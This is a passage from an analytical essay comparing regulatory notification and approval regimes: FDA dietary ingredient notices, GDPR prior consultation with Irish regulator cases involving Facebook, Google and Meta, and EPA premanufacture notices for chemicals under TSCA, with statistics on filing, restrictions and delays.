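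Companies that have already skipped a notice have another reason to keep quiet, because filing late means admitting that they have been selling an illegal product. The FDA's draft *Policy Regarding Certain New Dietary Ingredients and Dietary Supplements* (2022) would give them 180 days to file overdue notices without risking enforcement for the delay. The period would begin only once the agency finalised the policy, which was still a draft in August 2026. By June 2024 the FDA had given it a lower priority than the rest of its guidance on notices, according to SupplySide Supplement Journal's *FDA 'enforcement discretion' on NDIs takes back seat* (2024). In the same article, the Harvard physician Pieter Cohen called the draft "more smoke and mirrors". An amnesty also encourages late filing only if companies expect tougher enforcement when it ends.

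The industry disputes how many notices are missing. The FDA's 2016 draft guidance treated a notice as covering only the combination of ingredients it described, so a company that mixed the same new ingredient with something else would have to file again, according to the law firm Venable's *FDA Issues Long-Awaited New Draft Guidance* (2016). The American Herbal Products Association replied that supplements containing a new ingredient do not each need their own notice, and that ingredient suppliers should be able to file broad notices covering many uses. Suppose a supplier notifies the FDA of a new plant extract, and forty brands then put it in forty different mixtures that the notice didn't describe. Forty notices would be missing under the FDA's reading, but there might be none missing under the industry's.

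An earlier FDA draft, from 2011, drew more than 7,000 comments. The Council for Responsible Nutrition (CRN), a trade association, objected in *FDA Draft Guidance on New Dietary Ingredients for the Dietary Supplement Industry* that the agency seemed to be reviving the stricter approach it uses for food additives. But the industry does not deny that some companies broke the rule. In 2022 CRN welcomed the proposed amnesty and urged companies with "clearly defined new ingredients" to use it.

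### Whether a different trigger would help

In 2011, European authorities proposed narrowing the requirement so that organisations would notify them only of uses of data on an agreed list of risky ones. Candidates for the list included genetic data, biometric data and profiling that harms people. The authorities would get fewer notices and could ask for more detail in each. But they worried that organisations no longer required to notify would assume they could put less effort into complying with the rest of the law. The list would also need clear definitions, or companies would again decide for themselves that they fell outside it.

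In August 2026, the FDA proposed making GRAS notices mandatory so that it could see which substances companies had declared safe on their own (Masterson, 2026, *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notifications*). Officials stressed in an October webinar that qualifying substances would still not need approval (Sherman, 2026, *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments*). Under the proposal, companies would no longer be able to introduce a new ingredient in food and then use it in supplements without notifying the agency. The American College of Physicians wanted to go further and require approval for supplements themselves, but trade associations rejected the idea (Stern, 2026, *‘Not prescription drugs’*).

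The FDA has also tried to make the contents of a notice more predictable. Its final guidance on proving an ingredient's identity and safety allows more case-by-case judgement and suggests 25 years as a benchmark for a history of safe use (Daniells, *NDI notifications*, October 2026). This may lower the cost of filing for companies that were unsure what evidence they needed, but it will do less to persuade companies to file if they expect never to get caught.

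To catch those who don't file, an authority needs a list of products or companies from some source other than the notices. Leith needed only a telephone directory and the register's public search page to find that most of the solicitors were missing from it, and the British regulator could have done the same for other professions. Supplements are harder to check, because a label lists the ingredients but doesn't show when they first went on sale.

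More filing would also require more staff to read the filings. In December 2003, Bulgaria's data protection authority had four employees and 227,251 applications for registration. In 2006, it had 274,446 applications and 31,970 registrations. Anyone who judged compliance from the register alone would have mistaken the authority's backlog for a failure to file, and pursuing the organisations that had not applied would have made the backlog longer.

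## Prior consultation under European data protection law

Under prior consultation, part of what replaced general registration in the EU, an organisation has to consult the data protection authority only if it concludes that its plan would still be highly risky after it has added safeguards. Few organisations reach that conclusion, and outsiders can't easily check the judgement. A supplement maker also decides for itself whether its ingredient is new, but an official with enough time could check the answer.

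### From impact assessment to advice

The procedure starts with an impact assessment, which Article 35 of the GDPR requires before an organisation uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The law's examples include large-scale use of health data and systematic monitoring of public places. In the assessment, the organisation must describe its plan, consider whether it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks and set out safeguards. It keeps the document and does not normally have to send it to anyone.

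The organisation then judges how much risk remains after its safeguards. Article 36 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* ties the duty to consult to the risk that the plan would pose "in the absence of measures taken by the controller" to reduce it. Read literally, that could mean the risk before any safeguards, so almost every plan that needed an assessment would also need a consultation. Authorities read it more narrowly. According to *The requests for prior consultation* (Osiej and Czarnecki, 2020), the Polish authority described consultation as a step for exceptional cases, where an organisation can't reduce the risk by reasonable means given the available technology and the cost. British officials describe the trigger in much the same way.

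Suppose a hospital wants an outside company to analyse its patient records. It first has to assess the risk. If it then removes the names, limits who can see the records and judges the remaining risk to be moderate, it can go ahead without telling the authority. If it still thinks the risk is high, it has to consult the authority first.

A consultation file contains far more than the old registration form did. The organisation must send the full impact assessment, the purposes and means of the processing, the safeguards, each one's responsibilities if several organisations are involved, and anything else the authority asks for. The authority has eight weeks to give written advice, and can extend this to fourteen if it tells the organisation within the first month. It can also pause the deadline while it waits for information, so the process can take longer than fourteen weeks, and a company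 with a launch date can't be sure when it will end.

An authority can back its advice with its powers under Article 58. It can demand documents, inspect premises, warn an organisation that its plan is likely to break the law, order changes or ban the processing. It holds these powers over every organisation that handles personal data, including those that never consult, so a consultation gives the authority earlier information but no extra power. Countries can also require the authority's permission for work in the public interest, such as social protection or public health, which turns consultation into an approval rule for those projects.

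### The cost of admitting a high risk

Many organisations score a risk by multiplying its likelihood by its severity. Suppose a company rates both from 1 to 5 and treats a score of 15 or more as high. It first scores a planned system at 4 × 4 = 16. Then it adds encryption and lowers the likelihood to 3, which brings the score down to 12, so it does not have to consult the authority. If the encryption does make a leak less likely, the consultation rule has led to a safer product without the authority receiving anything. If the encryption does little, and the team chose 3 because a 4 would have delayed the launch, the rule has changed only the company's paperwork. The finished assessment might look the same in both cases.

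In the model described earlier, a developer could avoid the costs of filing and waiting by switching to a safer design that needed no notice. When the developer's own risk assessment determines whether notice is required, the developer can also avoid those costs by keeping the riskier design and giving it a lower score. Lowering the score is cheaper than switching whenever the safer design costs anything to build, unless the developer expects the authority to check the score.

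British law allows fines of up to £8.7 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, for breaches of this group of duties, according to the UK government. But to impose one, an authority would have to learn of the plan, obtain the assessment and show that the score was wrong, not merely debatable. That takes staff, and 87 percent of European authorities said they were short of staff in a report cited by Puljak et al. (2023). Some officials told the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights that their authority lacked the resources to open investigations on its own initiative (*GDPR in practice*, 2024).

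Osiej and Czarnecki, who write for the Polish data protection website GDPR.pl, argue that companies misjudge the incentive to consult, because an organisation that consults gets a binding opinion, which in practice removes the risk that the authority will later find a violation. This seems too optimistic. Article 36 requires the authority to give written advice only if it sees a problem, and nothing in the article protects an organisation that consulted from later enforcement. The Irish regulator also encourages early contact, but the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran summarises that advice under the heading "Engagement not endorsement" in *Headlines from the DPC's Annual Report 2024*.

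### How many organisations consult

Osiej and Czarnecki asked European authorities how many requests for prior consultation they had received. Their figures, published in October 2020, cover a little over two years from May 2018, when the GDPR began to apply. Osiej and Czarnecki also reported how many fines some of the authorities had imposed.

| Country | Requests for prior consultation | Fines |
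|---|---|---|
| Finland | 90 | 5 |
| Croatia | 35 | Not given |
| Sweden | 30 | Not given |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 3 |
| Latvia | 5 | 2 |
| Iceland | 5 | 2 |
| Germany | 1 | 26 |
| Poland | None that led to advice | 9 |

Poland's data protection authority received its first request in October 2018 but gave no advice because the paperwork was defective. It received a few other letters headed "request for prior consultation", but these were general questions about the law.

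Finland, with about 5.5 million people, had ninety times as many requests as Germany, with about 83 million. Finnish organisations are unlikely to have had that many more risky plans. The German figure may be incomplete, since each German state has its own authority and the survey relied on what the authorities sent back. Authorities may also have counted different things. Puljak et al. surveyed authorities in 30 countries, received answers from 13, and found no uniform way of keeping statistics. Some authorities did not record how many requests for guidance they received.

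National law affects the counts too. Italy sends certain medical research projects through the Article 36 procedure, according to Puljak et al., so an Italian total would include some filings prompted more by the type of project than by an organisation's own view of the risk. Some authorities may also hear from people more often. Of the seven that gave Puljak et al. figures on scientific research, Finland's reported the most requests and complaints, 132 between January 2015 and May 2020, while Latvia's reported none.

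Later evidence suggests that consultation stayed rare, although none of it includes figures for the number of requests. Between June 2022 and June 2023, FRA interviewed 70 staff members from the authorities of all 27 EU countries, and they reported very few requests. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, contributed a report to the European Commission's review of the GDPR. That report (EDPB, 2023) has sections on complaints, investigations and corrective measures, but no separate section on prior consultation.

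Authorities don't know how many impact assessments exist, because organisations send them in only when they consult, when an official asks or when they want informal advice. The number of consultations therefore can't show how often organisations judge the remaining risk to be high. FRA's interviewees thought that the number of assessments, like the number of consultations, was low.

### Why the numbers are low

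The favourable explanation is that organisations find serious risks and reduce them, so few plans still need a consultation. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) gave some support to this view in its *Response to DCMS consultation* (2021), where it told the government that impact assessments make organisations map their use of data and record the risks, which can lead them to change their plans. The ICO also pointed out that organisations have to satisfy themselves that they don't need to consult, so the duty can affect projects the regulator never sees. However, it gave no count of such changes, and it was defending a procedure it runs.

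The other explanation is that organisations avoid consulting the data protection authority. Osiej and Czarnecki wrote that, in their experience, Polish managers often did so because they feared the authority's reaction, including fines. Some of FRA's interviewees described public bodies that started using data without consulting the authority because they feared or distrusted it. These accounts come from practitioners and officials, so they show that avoidance happens but not how often.

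The figures on fines are weaker evidence. Osiej and Czarnecki saw signs that countries with fewer fines had more consultations, but said they had too little data to establish a cause. The pattern depends on Germany and Poland. Among the other four countries for which they give both figures, Finland had the most fines and also the most consultations. Even if the pattern were strong, consultations might be reducing fines rather than the other way around, since an authority that settles problems in advance may have less to punish.

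FRA's interviewees mostly thought consultations were missing because many organisations do not understand the risks of their work, especially when they develop AI systems, rather than because of mitigation or avoidance. An organisation that never carries out an assessment can't find a high remaining risk, and it has no score to manipulate. If assessments are as rare as the interviewees believed, their absence probably accounts for many of the missing consultations, and mitigation for too few to support the favourable explanation.

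To learn whether organisations are reducing risks or just avoiding the trigger for consultation, an authority could collect a random sample of assessments that ended without one, along with their earlier drafts. Independent reviewers would score the remaining risk without seeing the organisation's own score. If organisations were reducing risks, the drafts would show new safeguards and the reviewers would mostly agree with the final scores. If organisations were avoiding the trigger, scores would bunch just below the threshold, late edits would change the scores but not the system, and reviewers would rate many more plans as high-risk than the organisations had. Finding organisations that skipped the assessment altogether would take a separate list, perhaps drawn from product announcements or government contracts.

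### Britain's plan to make consultation voluntary

British officials drew opposite conclusions from the low number of requests. When the government proposed ending the duty to consult in 2021, the ICO replied that the small number of requests showed the duty was not much of a burden. In June 2022 the government said that compliance with Article 36 was "low" and that it would go ahead with the proposal. It did not estimate how many organisations should have consulted, and without that figure the number of requests can't show either poor compliance or a light burden.

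The ICO also reported that one in four requests led to a warning about the intended processing. None of the warned organisations abandoned its plan, and the ICO said its involvement led them to add protections or take a different approach. This is direct evidence of redesign after filing, but it probably rests on very few projects. If the ICO had received only the ten requests in the 2020 survey, two or three would have led to warnings. Organisations that dropped a plan to avoid consulting would not appear in the ICO's figures.

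The government wanted to replace the duty with an incentive. Organisations could choose to consult, and the ICO could take that into account when deciding how to enforce the law against them. Most respondents to the government's consultation thought organisations would probably consult voluntarily. Some expected them to remain reluctant, particularly about new kinds of processing. The ICO preferred to keep the duty and make the threshold more flexible, so that it could respond to emerging risks and organisations could more easily tell when they had to consult.

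The change would have let researchers compare consultations before and after the duty ended, but the bill containing it fell just before the 2024 general election (Taylor Wessing, *Game set and match*, 2025). Its successor became law on 19 June 2025 and left the UK version of the GDPR in place, according to the UK government's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* guidance. The law firm Stephenson Harwood lists the planned changes to impact assessments among the proposals the new Act dropped. The duty to consult therefore appears to have survived in the UK.

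### Three launches in Ireland

Some of the clearest examples of products changing after a European authority heard about them seem to have happened outside Article 36. They involved Google and Facebook (later Meta), whose lead EU regulator is the Irish Data Protection Commission because their European headquarters are in Dublin. In each case the company contacted the regulator before launch, but none of the public statements describes that contact as a prior consultation.

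The regulator could demand documents and, if it found that a plan broke the GDPR, order changes or a ban, but it could not delay a launch simply because the company had told it late. It announced no ban in any of the three cases. The companies postponed their own plans, knowing that the regulator had these powers. The cases are a biased sample, because they became news when something went wrong. Companies that contacted the regulator early and launched on time would have attracted little attention.

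Facebook launched its dating service in the US in September 2019. It first told Ireland's Data Protection Commission on 3 February 2020 that it planned to launch the service in Europe ten days later, and it sent no impact assessment, according to the regulator's *DPC statement on Facebook dating feature* (2020). The regulator's officers inspected Facebook's Dublin offices on 10 February and collected documents. The next evening, Facebook told the regulator that it had postponed the launch.

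Facebook said it had no legal duty to notify the regulator of launches and had done so "as a courtesy" (Staines, 2020, *Facebook hits back at Irish regulator after postponing EU launch*). It also said it had an impact assessment and had shared it when asked. Facebook may have been right about the law, because Article 36 did not require it to consult the regulator if its assessment found no high remaining risk. Otherwise, Facebook would have needed to file by 19 December 2019 to give the regulator eight weeks before the planned launch.

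The service opened in 32 European countries in October 2020, about eight months late. Facebook told CNN (2020) that it had changed the sign-up process so that users would recognise Dating as a Facebook product covered by Facebook's terms, and had made it easier for users to choose which personal details, such as religious beliefs, to display. It described other items as clarifications, for example that the service shows a user's city and not their exact location. Some of these may only explain how the product already worked.

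Google told Ireland's Data Protection Commission in May 2023 that it planned to launch Bard, its AI chatbot, in the EU in June. Shortly before the planned launch, the regulator said that it had not received a detailed briefing or seen any supporting documents, according to RTÉ's *Data Protection Commission delays rollout of Google's 'Bard' AI tool*. It sent Google detailed questions, and Google paused the launch.

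Bard reached the EU on 13 July, about a month late. In The Irish Times' *Google launches Bard chatbot in Europe* (2023), the regulator's deputy commissioner said the regulator's involvement had led to several changes, mainly clearer information and new controls for users. For example, users could refuse to let Google review their conversations. They could also opt out of having their data collected, according to a Reuters report cited by Fortune (2023). Google also agreed to send the regulator a report after three months.

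Bard and Facebook Dating were both already running outside the EU, so each had an earlier version to compare with the European one. This comparison could show which controls were new, but it would not prove that the regulator's questions caused them, since a company might adapt a product for European law anyway or introduce the same controls everywhere at once.

In 2024 Meta planned to train its AI models on photos, captions and posts from Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland, Hamburg DPAs take action on Meta's AI training model* reports that European users could opt out until 26 June. Meta's contact with Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) began in March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Commission issued statement following Meta's introduction of additional safeguards*. On 14 June the DPC welcomed Meta's decision to pause and said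 the decision followed "intensive engagement" (*The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI*, 2024).

Meta said that the regulator had asked for the delay on behalf of the European authorities, and that the company was disappointed because those authorities had known of the plan since March. Early notice alone therefore can't explain why Meta paused in June. By then the privacy group noyb had filed complaints in 11 countries, according to ITPro's *Meta delays plans to train AI using European user data*. The complaints may have mattered as much as the notice, and noyb could have filed them even if Meta hadn't notified the regulator.

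After the European Data Protection Board issued an opinion on AI models, Meta revised its proposal and planned to begin training on 27 May 2025, eleven months after the original opt-out deadline. According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI*, Meta made its notices clearer, lengthened the notice period and simplified the objection form. Meta also updated its risk assessments and had to report by October 2025 on how well its safeguards worked, according to Euronews (2025). Meta kept its basic plan to train on adults' public posts unless they objected.

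## Premanufacture notices for chemicals, before and after the 2016 reform

The three Irish cases show that a company may postpone or alter a product after telling a regulator about it, but they are too few to show how often that happens. American chemical law has produced tens of thousands of cases. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), companies could treat the EPA's silence on a premanufacture notice as permission, until Congress ended that rule in June 2016. The contents of the notice changed much less, so comparing the years before and after the reform nearly isolates the effect of requiring the EPA's decision.

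### One notice under the old law

A company that wanted to start selling a new solvent in 2005 had to submit a notice identifying the chemical and giving the planned production process, volume and uses. The notice also had to cover by-products, disposal, workers' likely exposure and releases from the factory. The company had to include any test results it held, but it did not have to run tests unless the EPA had issued a rule requiring them. According to *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a Government Accountability Office report to Congress, the EPA estimated that most notices included no test data of any kind and only about 15 percent included health or safety test data.

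Companies had little reason to test voluntarily. Tests could take more than a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the company had to submit whatever it found. The model by Figueroa and colleagues, described earlier, predicts this reluctance to test.

EPA scientists therefore had to judge most new chemicals by comparing them with tested substances of similar molecular structure and by using models to predict toxicity. Bloomberg Law's *New Chemicals Under New TSCA* (2018), a series by four people at Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm that helps companies register chemicals, describes the routine. One team checked the chemical's identity and properties, another rated its likely hazards, and others estimated how much would reach people and the environment. Staff then met to decide whether the chemical could go ahead or needed a fuller review. About one notice in five got the fuller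 review.

The EU required companies to submit test data when they notified a new chemical, and in 1993 EU authorities and the EPA compared the EPA's predictions with those data. The EPA's methods were good at spotting chemicals that break down slowly in the environment and worse at spotting those that break down readily. A later industry study of polymers found that the models predicted toxicity to rainbow trout very accurately but were wrong about a quarter of the time for algae. GAO was most doubtful about predictions of general effects on human health. EPA officials thought the models raised false alarms more often than they missed hazards, though they based this on limited validation.

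Europe got better information by making companies pay for tests before they knew whether a product would sell. At the costs GAO reports, a chemical with expected profits of $100,000 might not have been worth notifying. The European requirement therefore probably kept some small-volume chemicals off the market. The 1993 comparison can't show how many, because it covered only chemicals that companies had notified.

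If the EPA raised no objection to the solvent within 90 days, it "dropped" the case and the company could begin production. The company had to send a notice of commencement within 30 days of its first batch, which put the solvent on the national inventory of existing chemicals. If the EPA was worried, it usually negotiated a consent order that let the company make the solvent on conditions such as protective measures for workers or toxicity tests once production reached a set volume. The company could also withdraw its notice.

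Once the review was over, the company did not have to keep to the plan in its notice. It could tell the EPA it would make five tonnes a year for closed industrial equipment, and later sell 500 tonnes in household cleaners. It had to submit a second notice only if the EPA had issued a significant new use rule (SNUR) for the chemical, which lists the changes a company must report in advance. By 2005 the EPA had issued such rules for about 570 of the 32,000 chemicals for which it had received notices.

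### What happened to 40,151 notices

EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* gives totals for the whole life of the old system.

| Outcome, 1979 to June 2016 | Notices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn in the face of EPA action | 2,082 | 5.2% |
| Consent order | 1,729 | 4.3% |
| SNUR without a consent order | 1,557 | 3.9% |
| None of these | 34,783 | 86.6% |

The EPA restricted a chemical, or its maker withdrew under pressure, in about 13 percent of cases. This is one of the few solid measurements of a reserve power's effect after companies file. It doesn't show that 13 percent of the chemicals were dangerous, or that the other 87 percent would have been the same without the law.

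Many of the withdrawals depended as much on a chemical's expected sales as on its hazard. EPA officials told GAO that companies often withdrew a notice when the agency asked for tests and they were unsure how well the chemical would sell. A solvent that will earn $200,000, for example, isn't worth a $300,000 test, even if it proves safe. Companies were therefore more likely to abandon chemicals with small markets, which weren't necessarily the most harmful.

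Consent orders changed how companies made and handled chemicals but, judging by the published descriptions, seldom changed the chemicals themselves. The EPA rarely used its strongest power, which was to issue rules that took effect immediately. By 2005 it had issued such rules against only four new chemicals, all in 1984. It did so to stop people from adding nitrites to metalworking fluids that contained these chemicals, because the mixture could form a substance that causes cancer in laboratory animals.

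### Redesign before filing

The totals leave out any molecule that a chemist dropped in the laboratory because the EPA might object to it. A company loses little money by dropping a product that early. Ashford and Heaton (1983), in *Regulation and Technological Innovation in the Chemical Industry*, cite an estimate that 83 percent of the cost of developing a new chemical product comes after the applied research stage.

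Ashford and Heaton reviewed the early evidence, including studies by their own centre at MIT. They expected TSCA to inhibit some innovation, stimulate some and redirect some towards safer substitutes. In one study, completed in 1979, about 65 percent of the chemical companies interviewed had set up environmental affairs groups, which could act almost as internal regulators and reject products early in development.

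Companies would need some arrangement of this kind to redesign chemicals in advance, but the notice rule probably didn't create it. The study examined the regulation of lead, mercury, PCBs and vinyl chloride, and companies did not have to file premanufacture notices until July 1979. An EPA official argued in 1982 that the chemicals entering the market had become safer. That may be right, but Ashford and Heaton cite no safety measurements to support it.

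Industry estimates from the same period suggested that the law was sharply reducing innovation. Carl Umland compared the 600 to 700 notices a year that companies were then filing with two earlier estimates of 1,000 and 2,200 new chemicals a year, and inferred a drop of 35 to 70 percent. But the studies behind those estimates had found that only about 300 and 660 of the chemicals, respectively, would potentially fall under the law. Measured against those numbers, there was no drop. Ashford and Heaton didn't trust either baseline, so the corrected comparison doesn't prove that the law was harmless, but it shows that Umland's estimate depended on counting chemicals that never needed a notice.

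They also report that small companies often believed, wrongly, that they had to test a chemical before filing, and that some gave up for that reason. Misunderstanding a notice rule can thus lead companies to abandon products.

Today a company can find out much of what reviewers will object to before it files a notice. The EPA's *Reviewing New Chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* lists the chemical categories and predictive models the agency uses in its reviews. A chemist can check a structure against these and try another if the first looks likely to lead to an order. If companies do this, notices for chemicals in a category should become rarer after the EPA publishes that category, while notices for comparable chemicals outside it should not. The EPA could test this with its own files, but outsiders would struggle to do so because about 95 percent of notices contain information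 that the company claims is confidential.

Companies also have a financial reason to design products that fit an exemption. A company that makes no more than 10,000 kilograms of a chemical a year can apply for a low-volume exemption, and some polymers that meet set chemical criteria need no premanufacture notice. The estimates in EPA's *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request (ICR)* work out at about 250 hours and $100,000 for a premanufacture notice, about 110 hours and $38,000 for a low-volume or low-exposure exemption, and about 22 hours and less than $2,000 for an exempt polymer. A company whose polymer narrowly misses the criteria would save most of the cost of a notice by altering the molecule to meet them. If polymers that meet the criteria are in fact safer, the change would improve the product without any EPA review.

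Companies had filed 13,267 applications for the low-volume exemption by June 2016, about one for every three premanufacture notices. But new chemicals tend to be niche products with small sales, so many would have stayed under the exemption's 10,000-kilogram limit anyway. A cluster of planned volumes just below the limit would be better evidence that companies designed their products to fit the exemption.

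### When silence stopped meaning yes

Before the reform, the EPA made a formal decision on only about a fifth of notices and dropped the rest from review, according to its *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*. The reform requires a finding on every notice, which the EPA says increased its workload about fivefold. Companies now have to wait when the agency runs late.

By April 2025 the EPA had completed 2,267 cases under the new law. By its own classification, it let 34 percent of the chemicals go ahead without restrictions and 44 percent with restrictions. Companies withdrew another 21 percent. The EPA issued orders barring only 23 chemicals from the market, either permanently or until the company produced more information, and a court later threw out nine of those orders. So even under an approval rule, the EPA rarely refused a chemical outright, and the rule worked mainly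 through restrictions, withdrawals and delays.

Industry puts the share of restricted chemicals much higher. Engler (2026), in *Written Testimony of Richard E. Engler, Ph.D*, told a Senate committee that 85 percent of findings on premanufacture notices since the reform had included restrictions. The EPA's figures give 57 percent, excluding withdrawals. Most of the gap probably comes from different definitions. Engler counts a SNUR as a restriction, while the EPA counts a chemical as unrestricted if it found the chemical unlikely to pose an unreasonable risk, even if it also issued a SNUR.

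Belton (2019), in *Is TSCA Impeding Innovation in New Chemicals?*, measured delay by comparing chemicals that entered production in May and June 2014 with those that did so in the same months of 2018. The share that went from the start of review to production in under 100 days fell from 20 percent to 2 percent, and the share that took under 200 days fell from 60 percent to 41 percent. The average time was roughly the same in both years, but the sample leaves out chemicals still in review, so the true delay was probably longer.

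The American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026) reports that the EPA had 453 new chemicals under review in late May 2026. Of these, 416 were past the 90-day deadline and 307 had been waiting for more than a year. The Council is the industry's trade association and is campaigning to change the law, but the EPA's own count a year earlier was similar, at 427 notices. For 136 of those, about a third, the EPA was waiting for the company to send information or sign an order.

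### The fall from 50 percent to 20 percent

The last part of Bloomberg Law's series gave the best-known estimate of the reform's effect on innovation. Before the reform, companies went on to make about half of the chemicals for which they filed notices. For notices filed in fiscal 2017 (October 2016 to September 2017), the share was 21 percent. Engler and three co-authors called this evidence of "a decided adverse effect" on the commercialisation of new chemicals.

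Chemicals from the fiscal 2017 notices had less time to reach production than those from fiscal 2014, one of the paper's baselines. When the count stopped in May 2018, the 2017 notices were between 8 and 20 months old, while the 2014 notices were between 44 and 56 months old. According to the paper, most companies start production within two years of the EPA's decision, so many of the 2017 chemicals could still have entered production after the count ended.

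Two other comparisons partly address this problem. Companies had started making 24 of the chemicals notified in fiscal 2015 by 1 May 2015, but only five of those notified in fiscal 2018 by 1 May 2018. Both groups had at most seven months. Companies filed fewer notices in 2018, but the share of notified chemicals they had started making still fell by more than half. However, a count this early mostly measures how fast chemicals got through, not how many eventually would.

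They also looked at notices that were still under review when the law changed, whose reviews the EPA had to restart. Companies went on to make 33 percent of the chemicals in such notices from fiscal 2014, compared with 47 percent of the chemicals from that year whose reviews had finished under the old law. But a fiscal 2014 notice still pending in June 2016 had been under review for at least 20 months, when reviews normally took 90 days. It was probably already a difficult case and might have failed under either law.

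The EPA's later figures allow a longer comparison. The table leaves out the first years of the transition and fiscal 2015, when companies may already have been reacting to the bill.

| Yearly average | Fiscal 2010–14 | Fiscal 2021–24 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premanufacture notices | 622 | 181 | −71% |
| Low-volume exemption applications | 436 | 241 | −45% |
| Notices of commencement | 405 | 110 | −73% |

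Companies must file a similar notice for new microbes, which can also lead to a notice of commencement. Counting the microbe notices, there were 64 commencements for every 100 notices in the earlier period and 54 in the later one. These ratios don't follow individual chemicals, so a commencement in 2021 may belong to a notice from 2019. But dividing the later commencements by the notices filed two years before them gives almost the same ratio, 53 per 100. The share of notified chemicals that companies go on to make has probably fallen, but by much less than the drop from 50 to 20 percent.

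The long-run baseline is also uncertain. The EPA counted 14,206 commencements by 2016, equal to 35 percent of all premanufacture notices, but GAO reported that about 20,000 new chemicals had already gone into production by 2005. The two figures can't both be right unless they count different things.

Denison argues in *The damage done, Part 1* that companies were never serious about many of the chemicals for which they filed notices. He was a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group that wanted stricter reviews, and was writing early in the Biden administration. Since the reform, companies had reported starting production of only 45 percent of the chemicals that the EPA had found unlikely to pose an unreasonable risk, and 60 percent of those that could go ahead under a consent order. Before the reform, about half of all approved chemicals had also gone unmade.

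Ashford and Heaton describe an early example of the same pattern, from a study of reactive polymers, which are used in coatings, inks and adhesives. Companies marketed only about 29 percent of the polymers for which they submitted notices. The rest were "protective" filings, apparently made to keep the option of marketing the polymers later. If filing is cheap, companies file for products they may never make, so the fact that a chemical was never made is poor evidence that the review stopped it.

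### Why companies file fewer notices

The fall in notices is much larger than the fall in the share that lead to production, and needs a different explanation. Belton suggested that companies were waiting for the new requirements to become clearer, no longer thought it worth filing for chemicals with low expected profits, or expected the EPA to restrict the chemicals they filed for. Companies have now had ten years to learn the requirements, so waiting for clarity can't explain much of the fall that remains.

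The EPA also raised its fees. On 1 October 2018 the fee for a large company rose from $2,500 to $16,000, and in April 2024 the standard fee became $37,000. Companies filed 416 premanufacture notices in fiscal 2017 and 371 in fiscal 2018, then 178 in fiscal 2019, which began on the day of the first increase. Some may have filed early to avoid the higher fee, but then filings should have recovered the following year, when companies filed only 174.

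Filings seem to have dropped twice, first by about 37 percent in the two years after the reform, while the old fee still applied, and then by more than half when the fee rose. The first drop is the better measure of the effect of changing from notice to approval.

Low-volume exemptions offer a rough comparison group, since Congress made few changes to that part of the law. Applications for them fell by about 18 percent over the same two years. Subtracting this from the 37 percent leaves about 19 percentage points that might be due to the reform of premanufacture notices. This crude estimate could be too high if some companies shrank their plans to qualify for the exemption. It could also be too low, because the EPA became stricter about exemptions, denying 107 in fiscal 2017.

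Commencements fell by 73 percent, almost exactly as much as notices, so higher fees and tougher reviews can't have put off only speculative filings. The backlog explains only a little of the drop in commencements. In fiscal 2021 to 2024 the EPA received 858 notices of all kinds and completed 692 cases, a shortfall of about 42 a year. Even if companies had gone on to make every one of those chemicals, commencements would have averaged about 150 a year, compared with 405 before.

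Some of the lost chemicals were therefore probably ones that companies would have made under the old system. The data aren't enough to determine how many of them the reform prevented, because commencements had already dipped to 267 in fiscal 2015, before the law changed. Premanufacture notices had been declining for much longer, from an average of more than 1,000 a year over the life of the old system to only about 620 by the early 2010s. The counts also contain no information about whether the missing chemicals were dangerous, useful or trivial variations on existing products.

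Engler told the Senate that many companies now abandon a new chemical or never file for it, and launch it abroad instead, even in the EU. One client, Engler said, went into liquidation before the EPA finished a review that had lasted several years. Engler is well informed, having worked at the EPA for 17 years and now advising companies on hundreds of filings, but spoke for an industry coalition and did not name the clients.

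Some of the numbers in the testimony overstate the decline. Engler gave 364 commencements in 2015 and 42 in 2025, down 88 percent. The EPA counted 267 in fiscal 2015 and 124 in fiscal 2024, down 54 percent, and 63 in the first half of fiscal 2025 alone. The two series may cover different months or leave out different cases. Researchers could check the claim about foreign launches by counting the chemicals that American companies registered in Europe or Canada without notifying the EPA, before and after 2016.

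### Whether approval rewards safer design

An approval rule should give companies more reason to design safely than a notice rule does, because they can't sell anything until the authority is satisfied. But, as in the model described earlier, this works only if the authority objects less often to safer designs.

Engler claims that the EPA now makes little such distinction. According to the testimony, the agency restricts any chemical unless it rates the hazards to both health and the environment as low, whatever the actual risk and however much testing the company has done. One client had developed a plant-based, biodegradable laundry ingredient that was less toxic to aquatic life than competing ingredients. By Engler's account, the EPA restricted it even though it would have taken seven times the chemical's annual production to exceed the agency's threshold of concern at the known processing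 site. Engler also says that companies now avoid testing because it neither shortens the review nor prevents a restriction.

If this is accurate, companies have an incentive to reach the low-hazard category but none to make smaller improvements that fall short of it. The testimony doesn't show how many companies have responded by designing low-hazard chemicals, which would be a benefit of the rule. It also doesn't compare restricted chemicals with the ones they would have replaced.

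Engler argues that restrictions matter because customers avoid restricted chemicals even when they already take the required precautions, fearing the record-keeping and the fines, which can reach nearly $50,000 a day for missing documents. Denison's figures are evidence against this, since companies made a larger share of the chemicals under consent orders than of those the EPA had cleared. But the companies that agree to an order may be the ones most committed to selling the product, while the less committed withdraw. The pattern reversed for chemicals reviewed after mid-2018, with 28 percent of those under orders in production, compared with 43 percent of the others. Those chemicals had less time to enter production, and orders may take longer to negotiate, so neither comparison settles the question.

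### The dispute in 2026

Engler was speaking on 4 March 2026 at a hearing on a draft Senate bill that would renew the EPA's power to charge fees and would change how the agency reviews new chemicals. Engler wanted Congress to tell the EPA to disregard hypothetical uses and everyday hazards such as skin irritation. According to Bloomberg Government's *Republicans Deride ‘Burdensome’ EPA Chemicals Safety Reviews* (2026), Republicans on the committee agreed that the law was a burden on industry, while Democrats said the EPA lacked the staff to carry out any overhaul. Bergeson and Hutton (2026) reported that the House was working on a separate bill that would amend many more parts of the law.

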